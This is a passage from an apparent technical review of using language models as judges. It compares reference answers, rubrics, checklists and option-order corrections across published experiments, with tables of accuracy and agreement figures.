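Seeing the reasoning can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Reasoning can also make strong judges too suspicious. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 38% of the correct answers when it judged them alone and 68% when it saw the reasoning. When a small judge has no reference answer, it is safer to show it the final answer without the reasoning. In this test, that would have kept Qwen3-8B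 from accepting about a third of the wrong answers on Natural Questions.

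## Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge given only a question and an answer has to work out what a correct answer would contain. If the prompt also includes a reference answer, the judge can compare the two answers instead. A reference should therefore help most on questions the judge couldn't answer on its own.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving the judge a reference answer, mainly with questions about business and finance. In one, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 in March 2024 and $9,000 in March 2025, and the question is how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The business has paid $3,000 of that and records the other $4,875 as owed. An unaided judge must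 know the accounting rule and do the arithmetic, while a judge with the reference can look for 7,875 and 4,875.

Finance professionals wrote 160 such questions with reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, five of which also served as judges. Without a reference, the judges agreed fairly well with the experts on questions the judges had answered correctly (a kappa of 0.56) and poorly on those they had got wrong (0.22). A human-written reference raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.57. All four figures come from questions that GPT-4o could answer.

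Qwen2.5-7B answered only 46.3% of the finance questions correctly, so as a judge it often had to grade answers to questions beyond its ability. With a human reference answer, it could still judge better than GPT-4o did without one.

### One right answer or one good answer

Comparing an answer with a reference is simplest when a question has a single correct answer, because any mismatch then means the answer is wrong. Laddha and colleagues used questions of this kind in their tests of quick and long verdicts.

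Requests for advice or writing can have many good answers. For the question "What should I look for when buying a car?", a reference might list mileage, service history and rust. An answer that mentions none of these but covers safety ratings and running costs could be just as good. A reference can still show the judge what a good answer looks like, but a mismatch doesn't prove that an answer is bad.

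People write the most trustworthy references, but Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to create and check each question and its answer. Using a stronger model is far cheaper. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about $40 to have DeepSeek-V3 write 60,000 references for a training experiment. A judge can also write its own reference, but this adds no outside knowledge. Whoever writes the reference, it can be reused for every answer to the same question.

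### Eleven judges with GPT-4o's references

Shi and colleagues tested references written by GPT-4o on 11 open judges, seven of which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge picked the better answer in 1,385 human-labeled pairs, seeing every pair in both orders and giving no explanation. LLMBar supplied 419 pairs, treated as two test sets, ordinary and misleading. Another 200 pairs came from MT-Bench, 411 were pairs of summaries written to specific instructions, and 355 came from *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and covered tasks such as rewriting and extracting facts.

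A reference usually arrives together with a new prompt, so it is easy to credit the reference with an improvement that comes from the wording. Shi and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two, because they tested three prompts:

- The basic prompt came from LLMBar and contained general rules, such as putting precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness.
- A better prompt, still without a reference, told the judge to check every requirement and every fact, and to prefer brief answers unless the instruction asked for an explanation.
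- RefEval kept those rules and added the reference, describing it as "effective and factually correct". It told the judge to check facts against the reference, to consider how closely each answer matched it, and to mark down content that went beyond it.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five test sets.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Better prompt | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
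| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |

Shi and colleagues highlight Llama-3-8B's gain of 17.4 points, but 12.2 of those came from the better prompt and only 5.2 from adding the reference. Across the seven small judges, the better prompt added 5.4 points on average and the reference another 5.8. The split varied a lot between judges. Gemma-2-9B gained nothing from the better prompt but gained 4.9 points from the reference. Mistral-Nemo-12B lost 1.9 points with the better prompt, then gained 9.5 when the reference was added.

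The four larger judges gained an average of 1.4 points from the reference. They had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain why they gained less than the small judges, because the reference removed about 20% of the small judges' errors and only about 8% of the larger judges'. A more likely reason is that the larger judges already had most of the information in GPT-4o's references. GPT-4o's own accuracy as a judge rose only from 86.8% to 87.6% when it used its references.

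Size doesn't predict the gain reliably, however. Gemma-2-27B gained 4.8 points, almost the same as Gemma-2-9B, while Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.9. (Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant for every judge, which can't be right for a judge that got worse.)

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The better-prompt column in the table averages 75.8%, but the paper's summary gives 73.7% for the same prompt and the same 11 judges. In the summary, the better prompt adds 1.4 points and the reference adds 5.4, but the figures for individual judges put these gains at 3.8 and 4.2. The comparisons by size above use the figures for individual judges.

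In a separate test on four of the five sets, GPT-4o's references added 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 for Llama-3.1-70B, which gained only 0.3 in the table. The evidence that references help small judges is therefore firmer than the evidence that they do little for a 70B judge.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Adding a reference answer without much guidance helps a small judge only slightly. Shi and colleagues added GPT-4o's references to the basic prompt, labeled only as written by a strong AI assistant. Average accuracy across the six judges with at most 9 billion parameters rose from 67.9% to 69.4%. Replacing the better prompt with RefEval, which used the same references, raised average accuracy from 70.5% to 77.1%.

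With another prompt, RefMatch, the judge chose the answer more similar to the reference. The prompt included a warning that shared words and formatting don't count if an answer fails to do what the instruction asked. The six judges reached 74.6% with RefMatch, so a small judge can usually pick the better answer by similarity alone, but it does better when it also considers the instruction directly.

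The next table shows where the reference helped these six judges, in percent.

| Test set | Basic prompt | Better prompt | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 79.5 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 56.8 | 65.2 | 72.7 |
| MT-Bench | 71.8 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| Summaries | 67.0 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| HREF pairs | 64.6 | 70.2 | 80.8 |

RefEval also did better on the misleading pairs than PRePair, a method from Jeong and colleagues that analyses each answer separately before comparing them. PRePair scored 67.8% with these judges. Having a correct answer for comparison probably makes a judge less likely to choose a polished but wrong one.

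On MT-Bench, about half of the 8-point gain only offset a loss that the better prompt had caused. That prompt favors brief answers, which may work better on LLMBar, where extra content often breaks the instruction, than in open conversation.

References also raised agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% of verdicts under the better prompt to 81.4%. Most of that rise may follow from higher accuracy. If two judges make independent errors and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Raising a from 0.758 to 0.800 raises expected agreement from 63.3% to 68.0%, about the same increase that Shi and colleagues measured. Actual agreement is higher because judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

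### References from weaker models and from the judge itself

The quality of the reference made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B, the only small judge on which Shi and colleagues tested it. On four test sets, the judge scored 71.0% with the better prompt and no reference, and 73.5% with RefEval and references from GPT-4o. It scored 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B, an older model the same size as the judge.

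A mediocre reference may still be a useful point of comparison. Much of RefEval's benefit may also come from its extra rules, such as marking down unnecessary content, which would favour the same answers whatever the reference contained. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

A judge can also write its own answer and use it as the reference. With the basic prompt, this raised the 11 judges' average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.3%, while GPT-4o's references raised it to 74.0%. The six smallest judges gained 0.6 points overall from their own references. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 points on the misleading LLMBar pairs and 1.0 on the ordinary LLMBar pairs, but fell by between 0.5 and 1.5 points on each of the other three sets.

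This pattern makes sense if writing an answer helps the judge work out what the instruction requires but gives it no new facts. On the lease question, a judge might overlook that 2023 includes only nine months of the lease and write $10,500 in its reference. It would then accept an answer with the same mistake and reject the correct one.

Krumdick and colleagues found that this problem affects strong judges too. When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was only 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to the finance questions would have been faulty references. Self-written references are therefore a poor choice for a small judge on hard factual questions, although they may be worth trying when the main difficulty is following an instruction.

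### Scoring one answer against a reference

References also help in pointwise scoring. Shi and colleagues asked the same 11 judges to score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the judge's choice. Average accuracy was 67.8% with the basic prompt and 73.6% with a pointwise version of RefEval. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. These comparisons don't include an improved prompt without a reference, so an unknown share of each gain comes from the wording. The judges printed a single digit for each score, and using the probabilities they assigned to each digit would probably have broken many ties.

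In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) had analysts write reference answers to 330 questions about 33 companies' climate reports. A language model then answered the questions using passages retrieved from the reports. A person labelled each answer correct, incomplete or incorrect, and so did a small judge model that was given the reference answer.

On a coarse measure, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the human labels on 280 of the 330 answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model from 2024, on 277. On a strict measure, they agreed on 179 and 227. As percentages, that is 84.8% and 83.9% on the coarse measure and 54.2% and 68.8% on the strict one. (The paper prints 84.4% for Llama on the coarse measure and 68.7% for Claude on the strict one, but the counts give the figures here.)

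Mankour and colleagues describe the strict measure as counting only "correct" and the coarse one as counting "correct" and "incomplete". Their full table of Claude's verdicts shows more clearly what each measure counts. The strict measure counts the answers that the judge and the person labelled the same way, whether "correct", "incomplete" or "incorrect". The coarse measure treats "correct" and "incomplete" as one label, so it only measures agreement on whether an answer is incorrect. Subtracting the strict count from the coarse one shows how many of each judge's errors were confusions between "correct" and "incomplete".

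| Judge | Same label as the person | Confused "correct" and "incomplete" | Disagreed on whether the answer was incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 179 | 101 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 227 | 50 | 53 |

The small judge recognised incorrect answers as well as the large one did. It did worse overall only because it confused correct answers with incomplete ones twice as often. Identifying an incomplete answer is harder than noticing a contradiction, because the judge must go through the reference point by point and decide which missing details matter.

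Llama-3.1-8B's 54.2% on the strict measure is only 1.5 points above the 52.7% that a judge would have scored by calling every answer correct. On the coarse measure, that baseline is 71.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B was well above it. In a similar task, it would be safer to use this judge for two labels than for three.

Including the question in the prompt also helped. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only the reference and the answer, it matched 272 labels on the coarse measure and 165 on the strict one. Every condition in the test included a reference, so the results can't show how much the reference contributed.

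### A small judge that did worse with a reference

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, human references helped three large judges and harmed the small one. They collected 1,752 pairs of answers to 438 instructions in 11 kinds of task, and four people compared each pair without seeing the reference. The judges could also declare a tie. Agreement with the human choices rose from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4 and from 64.8% to 66.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. For the small Llama-3.1 judge, it fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. (Lyu and colleagues call this judge a 7B model, but the smallest Llama-3.1 has 8 billion parameters.)

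Open-ended tasks can't fully explain why the reference lowered the small judge's agreement. Agreement fell by 3.4 points on brainstorming, but it also fell by 2.3 points on questions whose answer was in a text that came with them. On those same questions, the reference raised Llama-3.1-70B's agreement by 8.2 points. The small judge improved on only two of the 11 tasks, extraction (by 1.0 point) and fact checking (by 4.7).

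The references did contain useful information. Lyu and colleagues also tried ROUGE, a simple formula that counts the words an answer shares with the reference, and picked the answer with more overlap. This matched the human choice 60.3% of the time overall and 70.3% of the time on questions that came with a text. On those questions, the small judge matched the human choice 47.2% of the time with the same references in its prompt, so it was evidently failing to use them.

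Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain level of ability before it can use a reference properly. Later results from Shi and colleagues make a fixed threshold unlikely, because RefEval raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 7.6 points. Shi and colleagues also tried Lyu and colleagues' prompts on the six judges with at most 9 billion parameters. With those prompts, GPT-4o's references raised accuracy on the HREF pairs from 74.4% to 75.9%, while RefEval reached 80.8%.

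The difference in instructions is the best candidate for explaining the conflict. Lyu and colleagues' prompt listed five questions for the judge to consider. Three required comparing the answers with the human one, and the other two concerned helpfulness and the judge's own taste. RefEval left out taste, presented the reference as correct and made closeness to it a separate criterion. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming and some other subjective tasks, but on the five tasks they kept, the small judge in the original experiment still lost an average of 1.6 points. The two experiments also differ in who wrote the references, but it seems unlikely that human references are harder for a small judge to use, since Lyu and colleagues found that they worked better than GPT-4-Turbo's for every judge they tested.

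### Good answers that don't match

The strongest objection to references is that they may lead a judge to reject good answers that differ from the reference. RefEval seems especially prone to this problem, because it has the judge mark down content that the reference doesn't contain. In the car example, the judge could penalise an answer for mentioning safety ratings.

The evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, references lowered Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on brainstorming by 2.8 points and on open questions by 3.2, but raised it by 6.2 on creative and other free writing. GPT-4-Turbo's agreement didn't change on brainstorming and rose by 1.7 points on open questions. We can infer little about brainstorming from RefEval's high scores, because Shi and colleagues excluded that task.

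Putting several references in one prompt seems to make judges less accurate than giving them just one. With RefEval and a single reference, the 11 judges averaged 78.2% accuracy across four test sets. When Shi and colleagues showed them three references at once and asked which answer was closer to the set as a whole, accuracy was 76.2%. It was 74.8% when the prompt asked which answer best matched any one of the three, even though that question allows for different kinds of good answer. These prompts also differed from RefEval in other ways, so the number of references may not be the only cause.

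Accuracy rose to 78.9% when the judge compared each pair several times, using a different model's reference each time, and the majority vote was taken as the verdict, which is a small gain for several times as many calls.

RevisEval, a 2025 method that Shi and colleagues discuss, uses a model to write a new reference adapted to the response being judged. An unusual but valid answer would then be compared with a reference that resembles it. But if the model doesn't notice a mistake in the response, it may repeat the mistake in the reference, and the mistake will then match the judge's reference.

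### Wrong references

Reference answers can be wrong. MT-Bench includes reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 answers and found faults in 15. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one through invalid reasoning. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the team's finance questions correctly, so it would have supplied a faulty reference for almost a third of them.

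To test the effect of wrong references, the researchers edited the human references so that each kept its style but reached a wrong conclusion. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered ones, so a wrong reference was much worse than none. References taken from unrelated questions did no clear harm, with a kappa of 0.50.

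Wrong references mainly cause judges to reject correct answers. Incorrect answers usually conflict with a wrong reference too, so judges still reject them. A judge that relied entirely on the altered references would have no basis for preferring correct answers, and its kappa would be close to 0. The judges' kappa was 0.21, so they relied on the references heavily but not entirely.

When given wrong references, the judges did no better on questions that they had answered correctly themselves. Kappa was 0.22 on those questions and 0.24 on the ones they had got wrong. The low kappa may come more from following the reference than from lacking the right answer, since a judge that treats the reference as correct has to reject any answer that contradicts it.

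These results can't show whether small judges defer more to a wrong reference than large ones do, because the figures combine judges of different sizes. Small judges might defer more because they are less able to spot the error, but even judges that could answer the question were misled, which gives some reason to doubt that size makes a difference.

The test with weaker references gives slight evidence in the other direction. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with Tulu-2-7B's, Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.2 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.4. A poor reference may affect a small judge less because the judge follows any reference less closely. However, a weak model's answer is often correct, so this doesn't test deliberately wrong references.

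Correcting the references helps large judges, though the evidence is limited. Shi and colleagues had an expert rewrite 23 references for LLMBar's misleading pairs without seeing the answers being compared. RefEval's accuracy then rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges. However, they had chosen the 23 from pairs that GPT-4o had judged incorrectly, so GPT-4o's score could not fall. They also didn't test any small judges.

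Anyone using a stronger model's reference answers can first check a sample by hand, starting with mathematics and other questions where a single mistake changes the answer. Reading some of the answers the judge rejected also helps to find wrong references, because a wrong reference makes the judge reject correct answers much more often than it makes the judge accept wrong ones.

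## Rubrics and the wording of criteria

A reference answer gives the judge one example of a good answer, while written criteria describe what makes any answer good. The criteria can be a few adjectives or a long list of questions, and papers call nearly all of these "rubrics".

Suppose a tenant asks a model to write a short email telling the landlord that the heater is broken, and a judge grades the email. The criteria could take four forms.

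| Form | What the judge's prompt contains |
|---|---|
| General qualities | "Rate the email from 1 to 5, considering clarity, tone and completeness." |
| Rubric for each score level | "5: clear, polite and complete. 4: one small omission. 3: clear request, but important details are missing. 2: the request is hard to find. 1: no usable request." |
| Rubric for one question | "A good email names the fault, says when it began, asks for a repair by a certain date and gives a phone number. Rate it from 1 to 5." |
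| Checklist | "Answer yes or no. Does the email say that the heater is broken? Does it say when the heater broke? Does it ask for a repair by a certain date? Does it give a phone number? Is it polite?" |

The first two forms would suit many other emails, but the last two suit only this request. Checklists can also be general, since a question such as "Is every word spelled correctly?" applies to any text.

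A program can compute the score from the judge's checklist answers. If the judge answers yes, yes, no, yes and yes, the email scores 4/5, or 0.8. On a scale of 1 to 5, that is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. If the third item, the repair date, matters most, it can count for 3 points and the others for 1 each. The same answers then score 4/7, or 0.57. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes RocketEval, a method that reweights its yes-or-no items in a similar way.

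### The case for written criteria

Criteria give judges a shared standard. Without them, one judge may take a "good" email to be a friendly one, while another looks for missing details. Criteria also split a hard judgment, such as whether an email deserves a 4, into easier ones, such as whether it includes a phone number. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents software for generating and scoring checklists, adds that yes-or-no answers avoid the position bias of comparisons and the subjectivity of numerical scores.

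Splitting the judgment can also reduce how much each mistake changes the score. Suppose a judge answers each of the five questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but it makes at most one mistake 92% of the time, so the score is seldom off by more than 0.2. This doesn't hold if the errors all go the same way. A judge that says yes to anything plausible will give good and bad emails nearly the same score, however many questions it answers.

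A rubric works only if the judge reads each criterion as its author meant it and gives a verdict that matches what it finds. Even a capable model can fail at the second step, as Han and Kim (2026) found while testing their judges in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Under one criterion for medical conversations, a response passed only if it did not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, read a response that contained only such questions. It correctly explained that the response failed, then recorded the criterion as met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving a reason.

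The criterion was negative, so "met" meant that something was absent. Wording every item so that "yes" means a better answer removes this source of error.

### Checklists with small judges

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared checklists with ordinary scores on 12 judges, three of them small. To make a checklist, people divide a quality such as fluency into parts and write a yes-or-no question for each part. GPT-4o then adds more questions. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leads to a more specific question about proper names. GPT-4o also removes duplicates, questions that don't fit the quality, and questions where "yes" wouldn't mean better text. The judge answers several questions in each prompt, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

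For the baseline, the judges used G-Eval's prompts and gave one score from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. They were tested on SummEval and Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of the supplied facts. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The averages by size are calculated from the individual judges' results.

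| Judge | SummEval, printed score | SummEval, checklist | Topical-Chat, printed score | Topical-Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Average, 7B to 9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Average, 22B to 32B | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Average, 70B to 123B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

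All three small judges improved on both tests, but most of the average gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose printed scores were unusually poor. The other two gained between 0.01 and 0.05. But Gemma-2-9B did better on SummEval when it explained its reasoning before printing a score (0.49) than when it used the checklist (0.43).

Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. The SummEval checklists have about 25 questions per quality, which allows about 26 different scores, while the baseline allows five. Weighting scores by their token probabilities also breaks ties, and it helped small judges a great deal in earlier experiments. Because the baseline here used printed scores, the results don't show that 25 questions do better than one weighted score.

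Lee and colleagues also measured how well judges of similar size agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With checklists on SummEval, alpha was 0.67 for the three largest judges, 0.56 for the medium-sized ones and 0.24 for the small ones. On Topical-Chat, the corresponding values were 0.67, 0.50 and 0.17.

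All the judges had the same questions, so the small judges must have answered many of them differently. This is the clearest evidence against the premise for small models. A yes-or-no question can be easy to read but hard to answer. For instance, to say whether a summary contains only facts from the article, a judge has to check every fact.

Even a judge that applied the checklist perfectly wouldn't have matched the human ratings exactly. When three people applied it to 20 summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original ratings, so the questions captured only part of what the original raters considered.

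The questions that GPT-4o added contributed little. Without them, the average correlation over all 12 judges fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on Topical-Chat. A user could probably get most of the benefit by spending a few hours writing a list of questions themselves.

### When the judge adds up its own answers

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found weaker benefits from checklists. They tested eight judges, including Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each question in six ways. One used the prompt from TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues in which a language model turns an instruction into two to eight yes-or-no items. The judge answered the items and then gave its own overall verdict. In the comparison condition, the judge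 had no checklist and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight judges with six checklist prompts and with no checklist, on 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, some of them adapted from three older test sets. Six of the judges, including three of the four small ones, did worst with no checklist. If checklists made no difference, we would expect about one judge in seven to do so, so the benefit is probably real, though Furuhashi and colleagues describe it as slight for small judges. TICK's prompt was the best of the six for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

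The judges also scored 250 single answers from 1 to 5. On this task, each of the four small judges did better with some checklists than with none, and worse with others. TICK's prompt was the worst setting for Qwen2.5-7B. With six kinds of checklist, mixed results like these could easily arise by chance.

Using checklists selectively worked better in some cases. The judge first compared a pair ten times without a checklist and used one only if its verdicts conflicted. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for pairs, but in none for single scores. It also takes a lot of computation, since the judge must make ten calls to decide whether to use a checklist.

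Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to see how each affected the judgments of Qwen2.5-7B. In checklists that had moved its judgments away from the human ones, about 40% of the items contributed to the shift. People who read a sample of these harmful items found over 85% of them reasonable. The paper suggests that the human raters applied their own standards inconsistently. Another possible explanation is that a 7B judge answers a reasonable question wrongly or gives it too much weight. The analysis covered only this one judge, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

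*CheckEval* may have found larger gains because a program adds up the answers, whereas here the judge had to weigh them itself. Jeong and colleagues' judges also often went wrong when weighing flaws. However, the two experiments used different tasks and baselines, and neither tried both ways of combining the same answers.

### Criteria written for one question

A rubric for a single question can mention details that a general one can't, but someone has to write a new one for each question. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) first has several models answer the question. The judge compares their answers, turns the differences into criteria and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. It then scores new answers one at a time, and the prompt includes a baseline answer that it has already graded.

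The method raised accuracy from 51.8% to 65.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 61.2% to 72.0% for GPT-4.1. A breakdown with DeepSeek-R1, a large thinking model, shows where such gains come from. Its accuracy was 56.9% without criteria, 61.3% when it wrote criteria directly from the question, and 64.7% when it derived them from different models' answers. Adding the baseline answer to the prompt raised accuracy further, to 69.6%. The criteria therefore account for about 8 of the 13 points gained. The baseline answer accounts for the rest, probably because it gives the judge something to compare with, as a reference answer does.

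The smallest judge in this test has 32 billion parameters. A 7B judge might be able to use such criteria, but it would be less likely to notice the differences needed to write good ones. A larger model could write the criteria once per question, much as GPT-4o wrote the checklists above.

### Agreement among judges without agreement with people

When several judges disagree about an answer, an unclear rubric may be the cause. Han and Kim tested whether fixing the unclear parts helps, using five commercial judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The last three are small only relative to other models in their product ranges. They are not known to be in the 7B to 13B class, so the results apply to small judges only by analogy.

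The procedure never looks at human labels:

- Claude Opus 5.5 splits each rubric into separate clauses, except for one test whose 34 official criteria stay as they are.
- The five judges mark each clause as passed or failed on a fifth of the data, and a program finds the clauses on which they disagree most.
- Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites up to half of the clauses for each quality, with a maximum of five. It sees the cases that divided the judges and the reasons they gave, and it adds examples where all five judges agreed.

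As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The tests were SummEval, HealthBench (medical conversations that doctors assessed) and Topical-Chat, this time with six rated qualities instead of four. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before the evaluation, which took 129,770 calls. The table shows results with the original rubric and then with the clarified one.

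| Test | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people | Measure of agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 | Kendall's tau |
| HealthBench | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 | F1 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 | Spearman correlation |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one figure, here averaged over the two possible verdicts.

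On SummEval, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control edits barely changed agreement, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But agreement with the human experts changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two tests, neither kind of agreement passed the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

When judges disagree about an unclear clause, their disagreement doesn't show which reading the human raters intended. Suppose a rubric asks for "the important points" and is rewritten to ask for every named person and date. The judges will now agree on which summaries pass, but their verdicts won't match those of a reader who cares about the main argument. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide how to fix them.

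The judges even matched people slightly better with the control rubrics than with the clarified ones on all three tests, although each difference could be due to chance. Splitting the SummEval rubric into a list without rewriting it didn't help either, as alpha fell from 0.577 to 0.556 and tau from 0.501 to 0.480. The judges still gave one overall score after reading the list, so this isn't evidence against checklists whose answers a program adds up.

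Han and Kim also discuss studies of other kinds of edits. Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026) measured how changes to rubrics affect agreement between people and automatic raters on essays and instruction following. Representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to increase agreement, while greater complexity reduced it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a rubric can itself affect the scores. An improvement after rewriting a rubric is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite fixed the intended problem, unless a control receives a similar rewrite.

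### The order of the score levels

A rubric that describes each score works like a multiple-choice question. The judge reads five descriptions and picks the one that fits best, so it might favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this on six open judges, two of which are small (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B).

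Swapping two answers reveals position bias in a comparison, but a rubric with five score descriptions needs more arrangements. Xu and colleagues use ten orders: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reverse. Each score then appears twice in each position. A judge that always picks the description of a 4 will therefore pick each position 20% of the time. If a judge always picks the last option instead, its ten scores will average 3 for any answer.

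The proposed correction averages the scores over the ten orders. The next table shows how often each judge chose the first and last options on SummEval, and how much the correction changed its Pearson correlation with human scores compared with ten runs in the usual order. An asterisk marks a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Judge | First option chosen | Last option chosen | Change on HANNA | Change on SummEval |
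|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | −0.009 | +0.050* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | −0.004 | +0.035* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.075* | +0.083* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.076* | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.070* | +0.027* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.021 | +0.018* |

The two small judges were less biased than Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, so a larger judge isn't necessarily less biased. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, while Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. For both small judges, the correction helped with summaries but made no clear difference with stories.

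Removing bias may not be the only reason for the gains. Averaging over ten different orders can also break ties, because it can give a score such as 3.7, while ten runs in the same order at temperature 0 give the same whole number almost every time. Qwen3.5-9B also improved on HANNA, from 0.22 to 0.31, when it sampled its scores at a higher temperature, although its position bias didn't shrink. A probability-weighted score might give some of the same benefit in one call.

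A user can get most of the gain without all ten orders. Across the six judges, three orders recovered 70% of the gain and five recovered 87%, while ten repeats of one order recovered only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and writing the options as continuous prose made the bias about 20% stronger. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third, which fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that examples help.

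A second kind of order effect appears when one prompt asks for scores on several criteria. On SummEval, Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion from its worst place in the list to its best raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score for it by 0.53 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and by 0.80 for the most affected criterion. The average shift was 0.21 points for Gemma-3-12B and between 0.23 and 0.43 for the four larger judges. They did not test the yes-or-no items that *AutoChecklist* recommends.

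Asking about each criterion in its own prompt would remove this effect but would require more calls. It is less clear that it would make a checklist more accurate, because Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test between asking questions singly and together.

### Lenient and strict instructions

A single sentence telling the judge how strict to be also sets a standard. Laddha and colleagues added such instructions to the task described earlier, in which the judge sees the correct answer and decides whether a solution is right. The lenient instruction was to give partial credit and forgive errors. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the five judges they tested.

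| Judge | Reply | No added instruction | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Quick | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Quick | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
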